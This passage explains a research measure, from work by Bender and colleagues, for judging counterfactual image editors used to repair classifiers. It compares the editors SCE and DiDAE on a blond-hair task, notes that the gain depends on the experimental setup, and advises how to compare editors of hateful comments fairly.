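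The measure is meant to detect edits that change a classifier's decision without changing anything meaningful. For example, an editor can add a faint pattern of pixels that makes many classifiers predict blond hair without visibly changing the hair. Other common scores can miss this because they also use classifiers to judge whether an edit worked, and the pattern may cause the same error in those. Bender and colleagues argue that training on such an edit "teaches the student nothing", where the student is the classifier under repair. Real photographs don't contain the pattern, so learning to ignore it shouldn't help the classifier recognize blond hair in them.

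In their results, the two kinds of score can rank editors differently. On the blond hair task, a second classifier confirmed the flip in 96.5% of images for SCE, an earlier editor, and 58.9% for DiDAE, the new one. But DiDAE had the higher gain, 35.5% against 23.4%. SCE often painted masks and odd textures onto faces. On a simple artificial task, SCE had the higher gain, 90.6% against 77.0%, so this measure doesn't always favor the new method.

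Editing traces can't directly inflate the gain, because the test images are untouched. But a positive gain doesn't show that the edits are free of traces, since Plumb and colleagues' grey boxes improved accuracy even where they revealed the label. Without a cleaner set of edits for comparison, the team can't tell how much larger the gain might have been.

The gain also depends on the rest of the experiment, and Bender and colleagues call it "coarse and teacher-dependent". On the blond hair task, the gain was 32.7% in one run with their standard setup, 20.9% when the teacher judged whole groups of similar edits at once, and 70.6% when the student was a simple classifier on top of an existing network. To compare two editors of hateful comments, the team should therefore use the same starting classifier, number of edits, teacher and test comments for both.
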